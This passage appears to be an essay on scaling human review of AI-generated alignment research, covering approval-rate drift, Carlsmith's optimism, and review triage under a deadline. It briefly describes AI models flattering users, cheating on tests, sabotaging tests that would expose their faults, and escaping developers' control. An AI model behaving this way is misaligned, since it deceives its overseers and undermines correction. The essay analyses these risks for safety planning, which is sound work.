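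A modest difference in approval rates can shift a programme away from conceptual work without anyone deciding that such work matters less. Suppose a group divides its effort equally between measurable and conceptual work, and its reviewers approve 60% of the measurable work and 40% of the conceptual work each quarter. If the group then divides each quarter's effort in proportion to the work approved in the previous quarter, conceptual work falls from 50% of the total to 40% after one quarter and to 12% after five.

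In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that progress is limited by the work most at risk. AI is rapidly automating technical execution, but people still have to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which questions matter. In March 2026, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if agents also choose how to measure success, a flaw in their measure can affect all the later research that uses it.

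An organiser can notice this shift by comparing the list of approved arguments with the map of what an upcoming decision depends on. If the number of approved arguments rises every month while the same decisive claims still have no reviewed arguments supporting them, the programme is selecting arguments for its reviewers' convenience.

### Carlsmith's reasons for optimism

Carlsmith takes these failures seriously but thinks researchers have a real chance of overcoming them. Models that flatter their users or cheat on tests also cause problems for companies that want AI to do biology or build better AI, so fixing these behaviors would be lucrative. Alignment experiments also have advantages over biology experiments, because researchers can inspect a model's internals and repeat an experiment at computer speed.

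Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring. A flawed safety case could allow a catastrophe, whereas a flawed result in other AI research may waste a training run. Companies may also solve the problem for biology too late to help alignment.

Conceptual claims are harder to test, but researchers can test the methods they use to judge them. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then checking whether physicists from other specialisms can reproduce them with the model's help. Researchers could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure which aids help those people catch them. A method that fails such a test is probably unfit for judging alignment arguments, but passing is weaker evidence that a method works, because researchers may not know how to plant the kinds of mistakes that matter.

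Finally, trust in a piece of work can rest on the process that produced it as well as on the work itself. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect couldn't have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Researchers can train an AI system on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the results to predict its behaviour on problems they can't check. They can also study its internal workings for signs of deception.

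Studying a model could save many reviewer-hours, because one study is relevant to every argument the model writes. Bowkis and colleagues object that people can't measure whether a skill carries over to a task if they can't judge performance on that task. Carlsmith would extrapolate from easier tasks, so the main question is whether the pattern continues once people can no longer check the answers.

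Evidence about a model's honesty is also currently unreliable. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in regular use from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Good results on checkable problems are therefore a reason to review a model's minor arguments less closely, but they are too weak to replace review of the decisive ones.

### Whether later work corrects the errors

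Another reply is that peer review was never reliable, and that science progressed because later work corrected its mistakes. Reviewers were overloaded long before language models. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues use this example themselves and accept that repeated attempts have corrected many errors in physics, but they note that this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

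For a safety decision, the correction also has to arrive in time. Suppose later work steadily exposes flaws that review missed, finding half of those remaining every two years. A developer who deploys a system three months after approving an argument has about an 8% chance of learning about a given flaw before deployment. If AI makes research ten times faster but also brings deployment ten times sooner, the chance is still about 8%.

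Most alignment arguments allow a second try. A bad definition of deception may waste a year of experiments, but researchers can replace it and start again. Some deployment mistakes are also recoverable. Pistillo and colleagues describe several incidents this year in which companies partly lost control of agents, and developers can learn from those. The claim that alignment can't rely on repeated attempts is therefore too broad.

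The case for reviewing an argument now is much stronger when a system could do irreversible harm or hide its faults. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such a system could influence the training of its successors and sabotage tests meant to expose faults. People would then be relying on the faulty system to help correct its own error. For each decisive argument, an organiser should ask how the team would learn that it was wrong, and what the team could still undo by then. If nobody can answer, the team should review the argument now rather than rely on later work to correct it.

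### Shortages that better models may not fix

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that structural barriers limit alignment research more than the abilities of AI systems do, and that progress depends on building up institutions. It criticises the more general hope, held by some researchers, that automation will speed up alignment research as AI systems become more capable and so more dangerous. Because of this hope, some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months.

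Reviewing time is a good example of such a barrier, because agents that write more don't add reviewers. Recruiting qualified people can take months, so a developer who waited until the critical period to start would be too late. This applies less to any part of the review that agents can take over, because better models do add capacity there.

### What to do when coverage is too low

Suppose a developer has to decide by Friday whether to use a new model for all its internal work. The decision depends on 60 arguments that each take three reviewer-hours to check, or 180 hours in total. The team has 100 hours, so it can check 33 of the arguments.

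Slowing production won't help by Friday, because the 60 arguments already exist. A cap can prevent the next shortage, but it leaves machines idle and means agents never write some sound work. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that its Claude sessions already spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. They add that competition increases the disadvantage of holding back, since companies expect an early lead to grow. A cap is therefore easiest to keep when the group has no competitors, or when its competitors accept a similar limit.

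Narrowing the claims that the decision relies on can immediately reduce the amount of review it needs. The developer might let the model write code that people and automated tests will check, but give it no access to training runs or safety tests. If only 30 of the arguments bear on that permission, reviewing them takes 90 hours and the team can finish by Friday. The developer loses the model's other uses for now. It also has to enforce the limits, and the decision then also depends on any argument that the model can't get around them.

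The team could also rely on fewer papers, but if an agent chooses them, the team has to trust its judgement about what matters. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent write a few new papers that summarise the findings of a large body of research. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone, and more accurate predictions would indicate a better summary. People would have much less to review, but a good summary would repeat any mistakes in the original conclusions.

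Postponing the decision by a week gives the team time to review the remaining 27 arguments. If each has a 1% chance of hiding a fatal flaw and reviewers catch half of such flaws, the team has about a 13% chance of finding at least one. The delay is then worthwhile if finding a flaw would avoid a loss at least eight times as large as the loss from waiting. This is likely to be true for a system that could do irreversible harm, and less likely for one the developer can withdraw the next day. The organiser also has to settle the list of arguments in advance, because agents that keep adding to it could use up the extra week.

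The developer can combine the last two options by allowing the checked coding work on Friday and postponing the rest. It can then use the model for that work while reviewers go through the other 30 arguments, so it has less reason to rush the reviewers.
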